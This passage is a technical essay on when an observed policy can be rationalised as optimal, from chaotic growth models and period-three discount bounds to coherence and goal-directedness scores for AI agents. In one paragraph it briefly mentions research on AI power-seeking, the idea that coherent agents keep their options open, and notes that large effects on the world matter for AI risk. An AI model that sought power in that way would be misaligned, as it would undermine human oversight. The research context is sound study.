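Economists used to concentrate on growth paths that settle down, but by the 1980s they knew that the best path could also be a cycle. In 1986, Boldrin and Montrucchio's *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths* proved that any twice differentiable map, including a chaotic one, is the optimal policy of some growth problem with a small enough discount factor. The proof constructs this problem using α-concavity, which requires a function to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount. The paper also works through an example with two sectors.

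A simple construction of this kind chooses the sum of the present payoff and the discounted future value first:

$$W(x,y) = -\tfrac12 y^2 + y\,h(x) - \tfrac12 K x^2.$$

For each $x$, $W(x,y)$ is largest at $y = h(x)$, so the value function is $V(x) = \tfrac12 h(x)^2 - \tfrac12 K x^2$. If we define $U(x,y) = W(x,y) - \gamma V(y)$, the Bellman equation holds. It remains only to check whether $U$ and $V$ are concave.

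For the logistic map, $K = 32$ works for every $\gamma$ up to 1/80. The second derivative of $V$ is at most −16, so $V$ is strictly concave. The second derivative of $U$ is at most −32 in $x$ and at most $-(1-40\gamma)$ in $y$. Both are negative, so $U$ is concave if their product is at least the square of the mixed derivative, which is at most 16. The product is at least $32(1-40\gamma)$, which is at least 16 when $\gamma \le 1/80$. A larger $\gamma$ makes it harder for $U$ to be concave because subtracting $\gamma V(y)$ adds upward curvature.

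An agent with a discount factor of 1/80 gives the next period's payoff a weight of 1.25%, so it barely plans ahead. The construction does not show whether a more patient agent could follow the same policy.

Kaushik Mitra's *On capital accumulation paths in a neoclassical stochastic growth model* extended Boldrin and Montrucchio's result to economies with random shocks to preferences or technology. An agent's own optimal choices can therefore produce complicated behaviour in uncertain environments as well as deterministic ones.

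### How far a policy may spread states apart

*Rationalizing Policy Functions by Dynamic Optimization* (Mitra and Sorger, 1999) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two functions $h$ and $V$ to be the optimal policy and value function of a concave problem. The main condition is an inequality relating $h$, $V$ and $\gamma$, which follows from averaging two of the agent's choices.

Suppose the agent moves from $x$ to $h(x)$ and from $z$ to $h(z)$. If it starts at the weighted average $x_t = (1-t)x + tz$, it can move to $y_t = (1-t)h(x) + t\,h(z)$. Since $U$ is concave, this move has at least the weighted average of the two payoffs. The optimal choice at $x_t$ must be at least as good, so

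$$V(x_t) \ge (1-t)\,U(x,h(x)) + t\,U(z,h(z)) + \gamma V(y_t).$$

By the Bellman equation, $U(x,h(x)) = V(x) - \gamma V(h(x))$, and likewise for $z$. Substituting these, dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ go to 0 gives

$$\gamma\,G(h(x),h(z)) \le G(x,z), \qquad G(x,z) = V(x) + V'(x)\cdot(z-x) - V(z).$$

The gap $G(x,z)$ is how far $V(z)$ lies below the tangent to $V$ at $x$. It is positive whenever $x$ and $z$ differ, because $V$ is strictly concave. If $V$ has a corner at $x$, or $x$ is at the edge of the set, $V'(x)$ means the slope in the direction of $z$.

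The inequality implies that one step of the policy can multiply the gap by at most $1/\gamma$. If $V(x) = -\tfrac12|x|^2$, the gap is half the squared distance between $x$ and $z$, so the policy can multiply distances by at most $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. The distance between two states can grow by about 2.6% per step when $\gamma = 0.95$, and can double when $\gamma = 1/4$. With other value functions, the gap depends on distance differently, and distances may grow more in a single step. But if the curvature of $V$ stays between two positive bounds, the same limit applies to the average growth rate of distances over many steps.

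The inequality is also enough to construct a payoff. Suppose that $V$ is strictly concave and has a continuous derivative, and that $h$ and $V$ satisfy the inequality for every pair of states. For each state $x$, take the plane

$$V(x) - \gamma V(h(x)) + V'(x)\cdot(z-x) - \gamma V'(h(x))\cdot(y-h(x)),$$

and let $U(z,y)$ be the height of the lowest of these planes at $(z,y)$. The minimum of a set of planes is always concave. At the policy's own move $(z,h(z))$, the inequality ensures that the plane belonging to $z$ is the lowest, so $U(z,h(z)) = V(z) - \gamma V(h(z))$. Moving to any other state $y$ is worth at most $V(z) - \gamma G(h(z),y)$, which is less than $V(z)$. The policy is therefore the only optimal one.

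With $V(z) = -\tfrac12|z|^2$, the payoff becomes

$$U(z,y) = -\tfrac12|z|^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}|y|^2 + \tfrac12\min_x\left[\,|x-z|^2 - \gamma\,|h(x)-y|^2\,\right].$$

This works if the policy never multiplies a distance by more than $1/\sqrt\gamma$. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if it never multiplies a distance by more than $L$, so an observer can explain any such policy for every discount factor $\gamma < 1$ with $\gamma \le 1/L^2$. Mitra and Sorger proved that every Lipschitz continuous function can be an optimal policy, including functions with corners, which Boldrin and Montrucchio's theorem does not cover.

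This test is weak if the observer doesn't know the discount factor. On an interval, joining any finite number of observed moves with straight lines gives a Lipschitz function, so no finite record of a deterministic policy can fail the test. The test is much stronger if the observer knows that the agent is patient. The discount factor can therefore decide the result here, although it made no difference in the successor test or the step-count test.

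Even a very patient agent may keep moving back and forth. The policy $h(x) = 1-x$ alternates between 0 and 1 when it starts at either end, and it has $L = 1$, so it passes for every $\gamma$ below 1. Always moving between A and B failed under state payoffs, but alternation passes here because $U(x,y)$ can reward the move itself, as with the ferry captain's fares.

Economists normally want $U$ to increase with present capital and decrease with the capital left for the next period, since leaving more means consuming less. The observer can arrange this by adding a steep enough linear function of the stocks to $V$, which doesn't change any gap. If the problem also has free disposal, so that the agent can throw away what it doesn't want, Mitra and Sorger's conditions describe exactly which policies and value functions are possible. Such problems include the standard growth model with a single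 good.

### Two chaotic policies

The tent map rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = \tfrac12$, and then falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. It has $L = 2$, so it passes for $\gamma \le 1/4$. No other value function can raise this limit. To see why, add the gap from $x$ to $z$ to the gap from $z$ to $x$. The values cancel, which leaves $(V'(x)-V'(z))(z-x)$. The policy sends the pair 0 and ½ to 0 and 1, and it also sends the pair ½ and 1 to 1 and 0. The inequality therefore requires

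$$\tfrac12\,[V'(0)-V'(\tfrac12)] \ge \gamma\,[V'(0)-V'(1)], \qquad \tfrac12\,[V'(\tfrac12)-V'(1)] \ge \gamma\,[V'(0)-V'(1)].$$

Adding these gives $\tfrac12 \ge 2\gamma$, because $V'(0)$ is greater than $V'(1)$. If $V$ has a corner at ½, the left-hand sides add up to even less.

The logistic map is steeper, with $L = 4$, so it passes for $\gamma \le 1/16$, five times the limit from the construction with $K = 32$. If the curvature of $V$ is bounded, 1/16 is also the highest possible discount factor. There is a sequence of states near 0 in which the policy sends each state to the one before it. Each state is about a quarter as far from 0 as the previous one, so the squared distance shrinks by a factor of about 16 each time. The gap from 0 shrinks by at most a factor of $1/\gamma$. If $\gamma$ were greater than 1/16, the ratio of the gap to the squared distance would grow without limit, and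 so would the curvature of $V$.

Without the bound on curvature, a somewhat more patient agent can follow the logistic map. Take a value function with

$$V''(x) = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{x(1-x)}}.$$

Its slope is finite everywhere, but its curvature becomes infinite at 0 and 1. This value function explains the policy for $\gamma = 1/8$. Write $x = (1-\cos a)/2$ and $z = (1-\cos b)/2$, with both angles between 0 and $\pi/2$. The policy doubles the angles, and the gaps before and after the step are

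$$G(x,z) = \tfrac12\int_a^b(\theta-a)\sin\theta\,d\theta, \qquad G(h(x),h(z)) = 4\int_a^b(\theta-a)\sin\theta\cos\theta\,d\theta.$$

Since $\cos\theta$ is at most 1, the second gap is at most eight times the first. The argument extends to the other states because $V$ and $h$ are symmetric around ½. The limit of 1/4 still applies for every value function, because the logistic map sends 0, ½ and 1 to the same points as the tent map.

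How impatient these agents are depends on the length of a period. A discount factor of 1/4 means a discount rate of 300% a year if each period lasts a year, but only about 4.7% a year if it lasts 30 years. Chaotic investment is therefore easier to explain when a period is a generation than when it is a year.

### A policy that always fails

Some continuous policies fail for every discount factor. One is $h(x) = \sqrt[3]{x}$ on $[-1, 1]$. It leaves 0 fixed but moves nearby states away from it very quickly. For example, it sends 0.001 to 0.1, a hundred times as far from 0.

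Let $G(z)$ be the gap from 0 to a positive state $z$. The policy sends $z^3$ to $z$ and 0 to 0, so the inequality requires $G(z^3) \ge \gamma G(z)$. But $G$ is convex and equals 0 at $z = 0$, so shrinking $z$ by some factor shrinks $G$ by at least the same factor, which gives $G(z^3) \le z^2\,G(z)$. Both inequalities can hold only if $z^2 \ge \gamma$, and for any positive $\gamma$ a small enough $z$ violates this.

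The proof needs states on both sides of 0. If the interval began at 0, $V$ could be infinitely steep there, and the gap would not be finite.

### Cycles of period three

The inequality can limit the agent's patience even when the policy isn't chaotic everywhere. Mathematicians have studied cycles of period three closely because a continuous function from an interval to itself that has one also has cycles of every other length. *Period Three Implies Heavy Discounting* proved that, with a single stock and strict concavity, such a cycle can be optimal only if the discount rate exceeds 82%, which corresponds to a discount factor below about 0.55.

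In 1996, Tapan Mitra found the exact limit, $(3-\sqrt5)/2$, or about 0.38, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 162%. Nishimura and Yano (1996) found it independently in *On the least upper bound of discount factors that are compatible*. They described the cycle by a price for capital at each step and turned the question into a system of linear equations. The slopes of $V$ correspond to these prices in the inequality for gaps.

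The limit can be derived from two pairs of states. Let $a < b < c$, and suppose that the policy goes from $a$ to $b$, from $b$ to $c$ and from $c$ back to $a$. (The only other order is its mirror image.) Write $u$ and $v$ for the distances from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$, and $P$ and $Q$ for the amounts by which the slope of $V$ falls over these distances. The same sum of gaps as for the tent map gives

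$$uP \ge \gamma\,vQ, \qquad vQ \ge \gamma\,(u+v)(P+Q).$$

The product $(u+v)(P+Q)$ is never less than $(\sqrt{uP}+\sqrt{vQ})^2$. If we set $r = \sqrt{uP/(vQ)}$, the two conditions therefore require $r \ge \sqrt\gamma$ and $1 \ge \sqrt\gamma\,(r+1)$. Together they give

$$\gamma + \sqrt\gamma \le 1,$$

so $\sqrt\gamma$ is at most $(\sqrt5-1)/2$ and $\gamma$ is at most $(3-\sqrt5)/2$.

A policy made of two line segments reaches this limit. It cycles through the states 0, 0.618 and 1.618 in that order (the last two are rounded), and its graph joins the points for the three moves. The slopes are 1.618 and −1.618, so $1/L^2$ is about 0.382. The discount factor can equal the limit because $U$ only has to be concave. If $U$ had to be strictly concave, the inequality for gaps would be strict for any two different states, and the discount factor would have to be below $(3-\sqrt5)/2$ for this cycle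 and below 1/4 for the tent map.

Longer cycles do not always require more impatience. For example, a policy that moves from 0 to 1.1, then to 0.1, then to 1.2 and back to 0 alternates between two narrow clusters of states. The steepest line joining two points on its graph has a slope of −1.1, so an observer can explain this cycle of period four for discount factors up to about 0.83, more than twice the limit for period three. Narrowing the clusters brings the limit arbitrarily close to 1.

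Deng, Khan and Mitra (2020), in *Exact parametric restrictions for 3-cycles in the RSS model*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for cycles of period three in a two-sector model. These conditions involve the discount factor, how productive labour is and how quickly capital wears out.

All of these limits assume one agent with a constant discount factor. *Chaos with Time Inconsistent Policy Makers* (2026) considers policy makers who would later want to change their plans, and groups whose members share a public good. In its model, cycles and chaos can occur in equilibrium at any degree of inconsistency, if the policy makers care enough about the public good. An observer who treated such a group as a single consistent planner could misjudge its patience.

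### Kalman's linear rules

Control engineers had studied a similar question before the growth theorists. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear control rule is optimal for some quadratic cost. He considered a system that changes continuously according to $\dot x = Fx + gu$, where $u$ is a single control input, and a rule $u = -kx$ that brings it back to 0. The cost is the total over time of $x^{T}Qx + u^2$, where the observer may choose any $Q$ that never makes the first term negative. Under some technical conditions, the rule is optimal for such a cost exactly when

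$$|1 + k(i\omega I - F)^{-1}g| \ge 1 \quad\text{for every frequency } \omega.$$

In one dimension, this requires the controlled system to return to 0 at least as fast as the uncontrolled system moves towards or away from it. For example, suppose $\dot x = -x + u$, so a disturbance decays at rate 1 without control. The rule $u = \tfrac12 x$ slows this to a rate of ½. It fails Kalman's test because it uses control, which is penalized, to keep the system away from 0 for longer. If the same system is observed once per unit of time, the policy is $h(x) \approx 0.61x$, which passes Mitra and Sorger's test for every discount factor below 1. Kalman's test is stricter here because its cost function penalizes distance from 0 and use of the control separately, whereas a general concave payoff $U(x,y)$ can favour a slow return.

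## From pass or fail to a degree of coherence

An exact test can give the same result for an agent that makes one mistake and an agent that chooses at random. Suppose an agent chooses between every pair of ten items and follows a fixed ranking in all but one of the 45 choices. If the two items in that choice are neighbours in the ranking, the agent still passes, because its choices fit the same ranking with those two items swapped. Only nine pairs are neighbours, and a mistake on any of the other 36 creates a cycle, so the agent fails the strict test. If the mistake is on the best and worst items, all ten items lie on one cycle, so only constant values fit and the agent fails even the weak test.

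Real agents make mistakes, so an observer may prefer to measure how far a policy is from passing. The observer can allow every choice to be slightly wrong, or discard a few choices. Xu, Ngo and Soto proposed a different kind of score, based on how often a policy is optimal when the rewards are random.

### Allowing small errors

Wentworth's theorem extends to policies whose value is within some $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If such a policy ends in X when it could have reached Y, then $v(X) \ge v(Y) - \varepsilon$. If it also ends in Y when it could have reached X, the two values can differ by at most $\varepsilon$, whereas for an optimal policy they would have to be equal.

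These small differences add up. If one reversal links X to Y and another links Y to Z, the values of X and Z can differ by $2\varepsilon$. Wentworth also mentions a version that allows an error of $\varepsilon$ at each time step, so an agent can lose up to $T\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps.

A value of $\varepsilon$ means nothing until the observer fixes the scale of $V$, because dividing all the values by a thousand also divides the errors by a thousand. In the successor test, the observer can give the best state a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, and then look for the smallest $\varepsilon$ such that

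$$d_i \cdot V \ge -\varepsilon \text{ for every comparison } i, \qquad 0 \le V(s) \le 1 \text{ for every state } s.$$

This is a linear program once the observer has picked the best and worst states. With $n$ states there are $n(n-1)$ ways to pick them, and the observer can try them all.

When every action has a certain result, the comparison graph determines the smallest possible $\varepsilon$. Each arrow now allows the value to rise by at most $\varepsilon$ from the chosen state to the rejected one. The value rises by 1 from the worst state to the best, so if a route of $\ell$ arrows leads from one to the other, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $1/\ell$. The observer should therefore choose the two states that are farthest apart as the worst and best. If the shortest route from the worst state to the best has $D$ arrows, the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is $1/D$, and the observer can achieve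 it by giving each state a value equal to its distance from the worst state, divided by $D$. If there is no route from some state to another, the smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the policy passes the weak test.

For the policy that always moves between A and B, $D = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the largest error possible. The trader with three foods has $D = 2$ and $\varepsilon = \tfrac12$. For a trader that goes round a circle of 100 foods, $\varepsilon$ is only $1/99$. Its values would fall slightly in each of 99 trades and then jump back up in the last one. A small $\varepsilon$ therefore doesn't mean the agent's errors are harmless in total.

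The agent that made a mistake on the best and worst of ten items has $D = 3$, since the graph has a route from the ninth item to the tenth, then the first, then the second. Its $\varepsilon$ is therefore $\tfrac13$. An agent that tosses a coin for every pair usually gets the same result. So this measure doesn't solve the original problem, because it depends on the worst mistake, not the number of mistakes.

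Economists use a similar measure for shoppers, called Afriat's efficiency index, which Sydney Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. Suppose a shopper spends €10 on one basket when another would have cost €9, and later spends €10 on the second basket when the first would have cost €8. Her purchases contradict each other. If we count a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 90% of what she spent, the first purchase no longer reveals a preference, and the contradiction disappears. Her index is 0.9, which means that she may be wasting up to 10% of her money. Economists can use prices as a natural scale for errors, but an observer of a Markov decision process has to choose a scale.

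### Discarding choices

The observer could instead find the smallest number of choices to discard so that the rest pass. For the agent with one slip, that number is 1 out of 45. The corresponding measure for shoppers is the Houtman–Maks index, which Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks introduced in 1985. It is based on the largest set of purchases that some utility function can explain.

This count of mistakes is easy to interpret but hard to compute. Any directed graph can be turned into a set of decisions, one for each arrow from X to Y, in which the agent takes X and rejects Y. Finding the fewest choices to discard so that the rest pass the strict test is then the same as finding the fewest arrows to remove so that no cycle remains. This is the feedback arc set problem, which Richard Karp proved to be NP-complete in 1972, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

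A policy is easier to repair if it only has to pass the weak test. The observer only has to separate some state from another in the graph, which standard minimum-cut methods do quickly. But the repaired policy's values may explain very little. For example, they may only rank one item below all the rest.

A simple shortcut for the strict test is to start with the most reliable choices and add the others one at a time, skipping any that would complete a cycle. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Fang and Lan, 2026) uses this method to clean up noisy comparisons between states, and proves that no skipped comparison could be added back without creating a cycle. The method can still discard many more choices than necessary. Suppose an agent chooses X over Y, and for each of ten other items it chooses Y over the item and the item over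 X. Discarding the choice of X over Y leaves 20 of the 21 choices. But if the method starts with that choice, it must discard one choice for each of the ten items, so it keeps only 11.

The number of choices that remain should also be compared with a baseline. If every decision has two options, then for any ranking of the states, either the ranking or its reverse agrees with at least half of the choices. So even for a random policy, at least half of the choices remain, and usually more.

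### How often a random reward favours a policy

Xu, Ngo and Soto start from the fact that every policy is optimal for some action payoff. Some policies are optimal for many more payoffs than others, and they use this to define a score. Imagine two ways of producing a policy. One is to pick a policy at random, with all policies equally likely. The other is to draw a random reward between −1 and 1 for each transition and compute the optimal policy. The coherence of a policy $\pi$ is

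$$C(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})}.$$

The score is 1 if both methods are equally likely to produce $\pi$. It is 0 if random rewards never produce it, and it has no fixed upper limit.

The environment with A and B is small enough to compute the scores exactly. Always moving is optimal if a weighted average of the two payoffs for moving is at least as high as the payoff for staying in each state:

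$$\frac{r_{AB} + \gamma r_{BA}}{1+\gamma} \ge r_{AA}, \qquad \frac{r_{BA} + \gamma r_{AB}}{1+\gamma} \ge r_{BB}.$$

If an average is $m$, a random payoff for staying is below it with probability $(1+m)/2$. Multiplying the two probabilities and averaging over the payoffs for moving gives

$$P(\text{always move}) = \frac14\left(1 + \frac{2\gamma}{3(1+\gamma)^2}\right),$$

or about 29.2% for $\gamma = 0.9$. Similar calculations give the other rows of the table. The last column shows the scores if the random payoffs depend only on the state.

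| In A | In B | Chance of being optimal, random action payoffs | Score | Score with random state payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 2.9% | 0.12 | 0 |
| move | stay | 34.0% | 1.36 | 2 |
| stay | move | 34.0% | 1.36 | 2 |
| move | move | 29.2% | 1.17 | 0 |

With action payoffs, a policy of always moving scores almost as high as one of settling in one state. A policy of always staying scores much lower, because it is optimal only if the payoffs for staying in A and staying in B are nearly equal. Otherwise, an agent in the state with the lower payoff should move once and then collect the higher payoff forever.

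With state payoffs, the two policies that fail the successor test score 0, as does any other policy for which no strict values exist. Such a policy is optimal only for payoffs that produce exact ties, and these have probability 0 as long as no two actions in a state have the same effect. If strict values do exist, small changes to them don't affect any choice, so the policy is optimal for a whole region of state payoffs and has a positive score. Xu, Ngo and Soto mention state payoffs as an option, but their main definition uses payoffs on transitions, so the score depends entirely on how rarely payoffs make the policy optimal.

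Scores also depend on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0$, the best action in each state is the one with the highest payoff, so all policies are equally likely and every score is 1. Scores differ from 1 only because the agent cares about the future. This example suggests that the score cannot be used to distinguish policies produced by short-sighted agents from random ones, although Xu, Ngo and Soto argue informally that short-sighted policies will have low scores.

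### Estimating the score with a classifier

In larger environments, it would take a long time to get a useful estimate by drawing random rewards and counting how often one particular policy is optimal. Xu, Ngo and Soto therefore instead ask how likely it is that a given policy came from a random reward.

Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two methods produces the policy. Write $p$ for $P(\pi \mid \text{random reward})$ and $q$ for $P(\pi \mid \text{random policy})$. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the policy came from a random reward is

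$$c = \frac{\tfrac12 p}{\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 q} = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

Since $1 - c = q/(p+q)$, dividing gives

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{p}{q} = C(\pi).$$

A classifier that estimates $c$ therefore also estimates the score. For example, if it assigns an 80% probability to a policy having come from a random reward, the estimated score is 4. Training the classifier requires only many policies of both kinds, each labelled with the method that produced it.

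Xu, Ngo and Soto also wanted to favour simple explanations. In their sparse version, they draw a number $k$ between 1 and the number of transitions, then give random rewards to $k$ transitions and leave the rest at zero. On average, about half of the transitions have a reward. They also suggest a variant that draws nearly optimal policies, so that an agent doesn't lose all credit for a small mistake.

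Their main experiment used 10,000 randomly generated deterministic environments with ten states, four actions per state and a discount factor of 0.9. Every state had an action that left the agent where it was. For half of the environments, they drew sparse rewards and computed an optimal policy. For the other half, they drew the policy at random. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart without seeing the rewards.

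They tried three sets of inputs:

- the policy itself, together with the transitions and the discount factor
- how many steps the agent takes from each state before it enters a loop, and how long that loop is
- how many onward moves are available in the states the agent reaches, and in how many states it stays put forever

The number of states where the agent stays put was the best predictor, followed by the number of onward moves and the distance to a loop. Optimal policies stayed put less often and reached states with more onward moves. Combining the predictors improved accuracy by only about 1 to 4 percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than the much simpler logistic regression.

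Xu, Ngo and Soto see these patterns as weak evidence that coherent policies keep their options open, as earlier work on power-seeking by Alexander Turner and colleagues had suggested. The scores for A and B suggest a more modest explanation for the main predictor, which is that random rewards seldom make it optimal to stay put in many different states, whether or not keeping options open plays any part.

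The result also depended on the kind of environment. When Xu, Ngo and Soto drew all transition probabilities at random, 10,000 random rewards produced almost as many different optimal policies, and the most common one appeared only one to three times. They describe this distribution as roughly uniform, but the experiment could have missed large differences in likelihood. If there were a million policies, one that was ten times as likely as the average would be expected to appear only 0.1 times in 10,000 draws. Random deterministic environments without a guaranteed action for staying in the same state gave a similar but slightly weaker result. Their classifiers failed to distinguish policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones, because the two kinds of reward gave very similar results in such small environments.

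They call their model "somewhat hacky and inelegant" and note that the results might change with the discount factor, the sparsity or the definition of near-optimality. They add that heading for a high-reward part of a small environment may differ from having a large effect on the world, and that the latter matters more for the risks of AI.

A commenter suggested a measure that needs no random rewards or classifier. It takes the eigenvalues of the policy's transition matrix and adds up the absolute values of their real parts. A lower total means more coherence. With states A and B, the total is 1 for the policies that settle in one state and 2 for the other two, which agrees with the successor test. A coauthor compared this to the post's measure of the distance to a loop. The commenter replied that the two can differ, because an agent that does nothing enters a loop immediately but has a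 high total, equal to the number of states. The commenter had not tested the measure much.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, develop the same score further and call it goal-directedness. They also apply the idea to language models, where nobody can list all the policies or compute an optimal one. They fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Every token of an answer contributed to the training signal in the dense version, but only one or ten random tokens did in the sparse versions. They then trained a classifier to predict the kind of training from a model's internal activations.

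The classifier also worked on models trained on a different set of mathematics problems. It rated models trained on one token as the most sparsely trained, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then all tokens. Xu and Rivera report an accuracy of over 70% for the dense version. This shows that the density of the training signal has a detectable effect on a model, but not that the model pursues a distant goal. A model trained on one random token per answer still learns to predict text, and the experiment did not test whether it planned further ahead than the others.

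MacDermott and colleagues take a different approach in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They ask how well a utility function predicts what an agent does. For each level of expected utility the agent could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. These are called maximum-entropy policies, and they assume nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. The score is the predictive accuracy of the best of them. Compared with guessing uniformly among $k$ actions, it can be written as

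$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac1k\right)\right],$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over the maximum-entropy policies for the utility function $U$.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in state A or B and has one move left, and B has the higher final value. A maximum-entropy policy goes to B with the same probability from both states. If the agent always goes to B, such a policy can predict every move, and the score is 1 bit with a base-2 logarithm. If the agent always switches states or always stays, it ends in B half the time, and the best prediction is no better than a coin toss. Both of these policies score 0, so the measure agrees with the final-value test.

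Unlike the test, the score falls gradually as the agent makes more mistakes. An agent that goes to B 99% of the time scores 0.92 bits, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.28. An agent that always goes to A also scores 1 bit, even though $U$ favours B, because the maximum-entropy policies include one for the lowest achievable utility. The score measures how much the utility function helps to predict the agent, and an agent that reliably minimises utility is as predictable as one that reliably maximises it.

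If the observer doesn't know $U$ and looks for the utility function that best predicts the policy, the choice of payoffs matters again. With action payoffs, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, because some utility function predicts it perfectly.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It finds conceptual and technical problems in MacDermott and colleagues' definition, and argues that researchers who look for goals inside a model also have difficulty defining what counts as a goal. It suggests studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

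The scores for A and B support part of this conclusion. Always moving scores 1.17 with random action payoffs and 0 with random state payoffs, and an observer can't tell from the agent's behaviour which is right. But once the observer has chosen the payoffs and their distribution, the score is definite and others can check it. An observer can therefore compare two agents fairly by using the same assumptions for both, though other assumptions might change the result.

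### Consistency of learned value functions

So far the observer has had only a policy. Many AI systems also learn a value function, and Wentworth's first suggestion in the 2024 exchange was to check how closely that function satisfies the payoff-free Bellman equation. The observer can then use the size of the violation as a degree of coherence, without having to search for values.

Small violations can add up to large errors. In a game with ten turns left, a table that violates the equation by at most 1 at each turn can be wrong by up to 10, even if its final values are correct. With a discount factor $\gamma$ and no final turn, a violation of at most $\varepsilon$ in every state allows an error of up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ for $\gamma = 0.99$.

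Zhang and colleagues use consistency to improve learning instead of testing for it. Their agent receives ordinary rewards and estimates the value of each state. After each batch of experience, the method compares the current estimates with updated ones based on the reward and the next state. The differences suggest that some states should be ranked above others. Some of these rankings are wrong and may form cycles, so the method keeps the most reliable ones that don't form a cycle and penalises the value function for violating those. The method also looks for symmetric states, such as mirror images of the same situation, and encourages equal values for them.

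They tested the method on several tasks, including a chain of ten states with detours through a game of rock, paper, scissors, which is designed to create misleading cycles. The table shows their results for this chain, for Cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and for the Atari game Asterix:

| Task | Measure | Symmetry part only | Order part only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain with detours | Steps to reach a set score | 77 | 63 | 36 |
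| Chain with detours | Final score | 20.7 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| Cartpole | Steps to reach a set score | 313 | 861 | 192 |
| Cartpole | Final score | 292.6 | 271.8 | 321.9 |
| Asterix | Steps to reach a set score | 381 | 388 | 366 |
| Asterix | Final score | 310.8 | 309.2 | 368.2 |

On the chain, which was deliberately designed with cycles as an obstacle, adding the order part to the symmetry part roughly halved the learning time but raised the final score by only about 4%. On Cartpole, learning was much slower with the order part alone than with the symmetry part alone, so enforcing a consistent order is not enough by itself to make learning fast.

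The comparisons with established methods are harder to trust. Rainbow, a widely used learning method, has a final score of 9.8 on Cartpole, about what an agent gets by always pushing the cart in the same direction. On the chain, it reaches the set score after 9 steps, yet its score for learning speed is 0. On Pong, Rainbow has a higher score for learning speed than the new method, 2.549 to 1.122, but a lower final score. The differences between versions of the new method are therefore better evidence than its lead over Rainbow.
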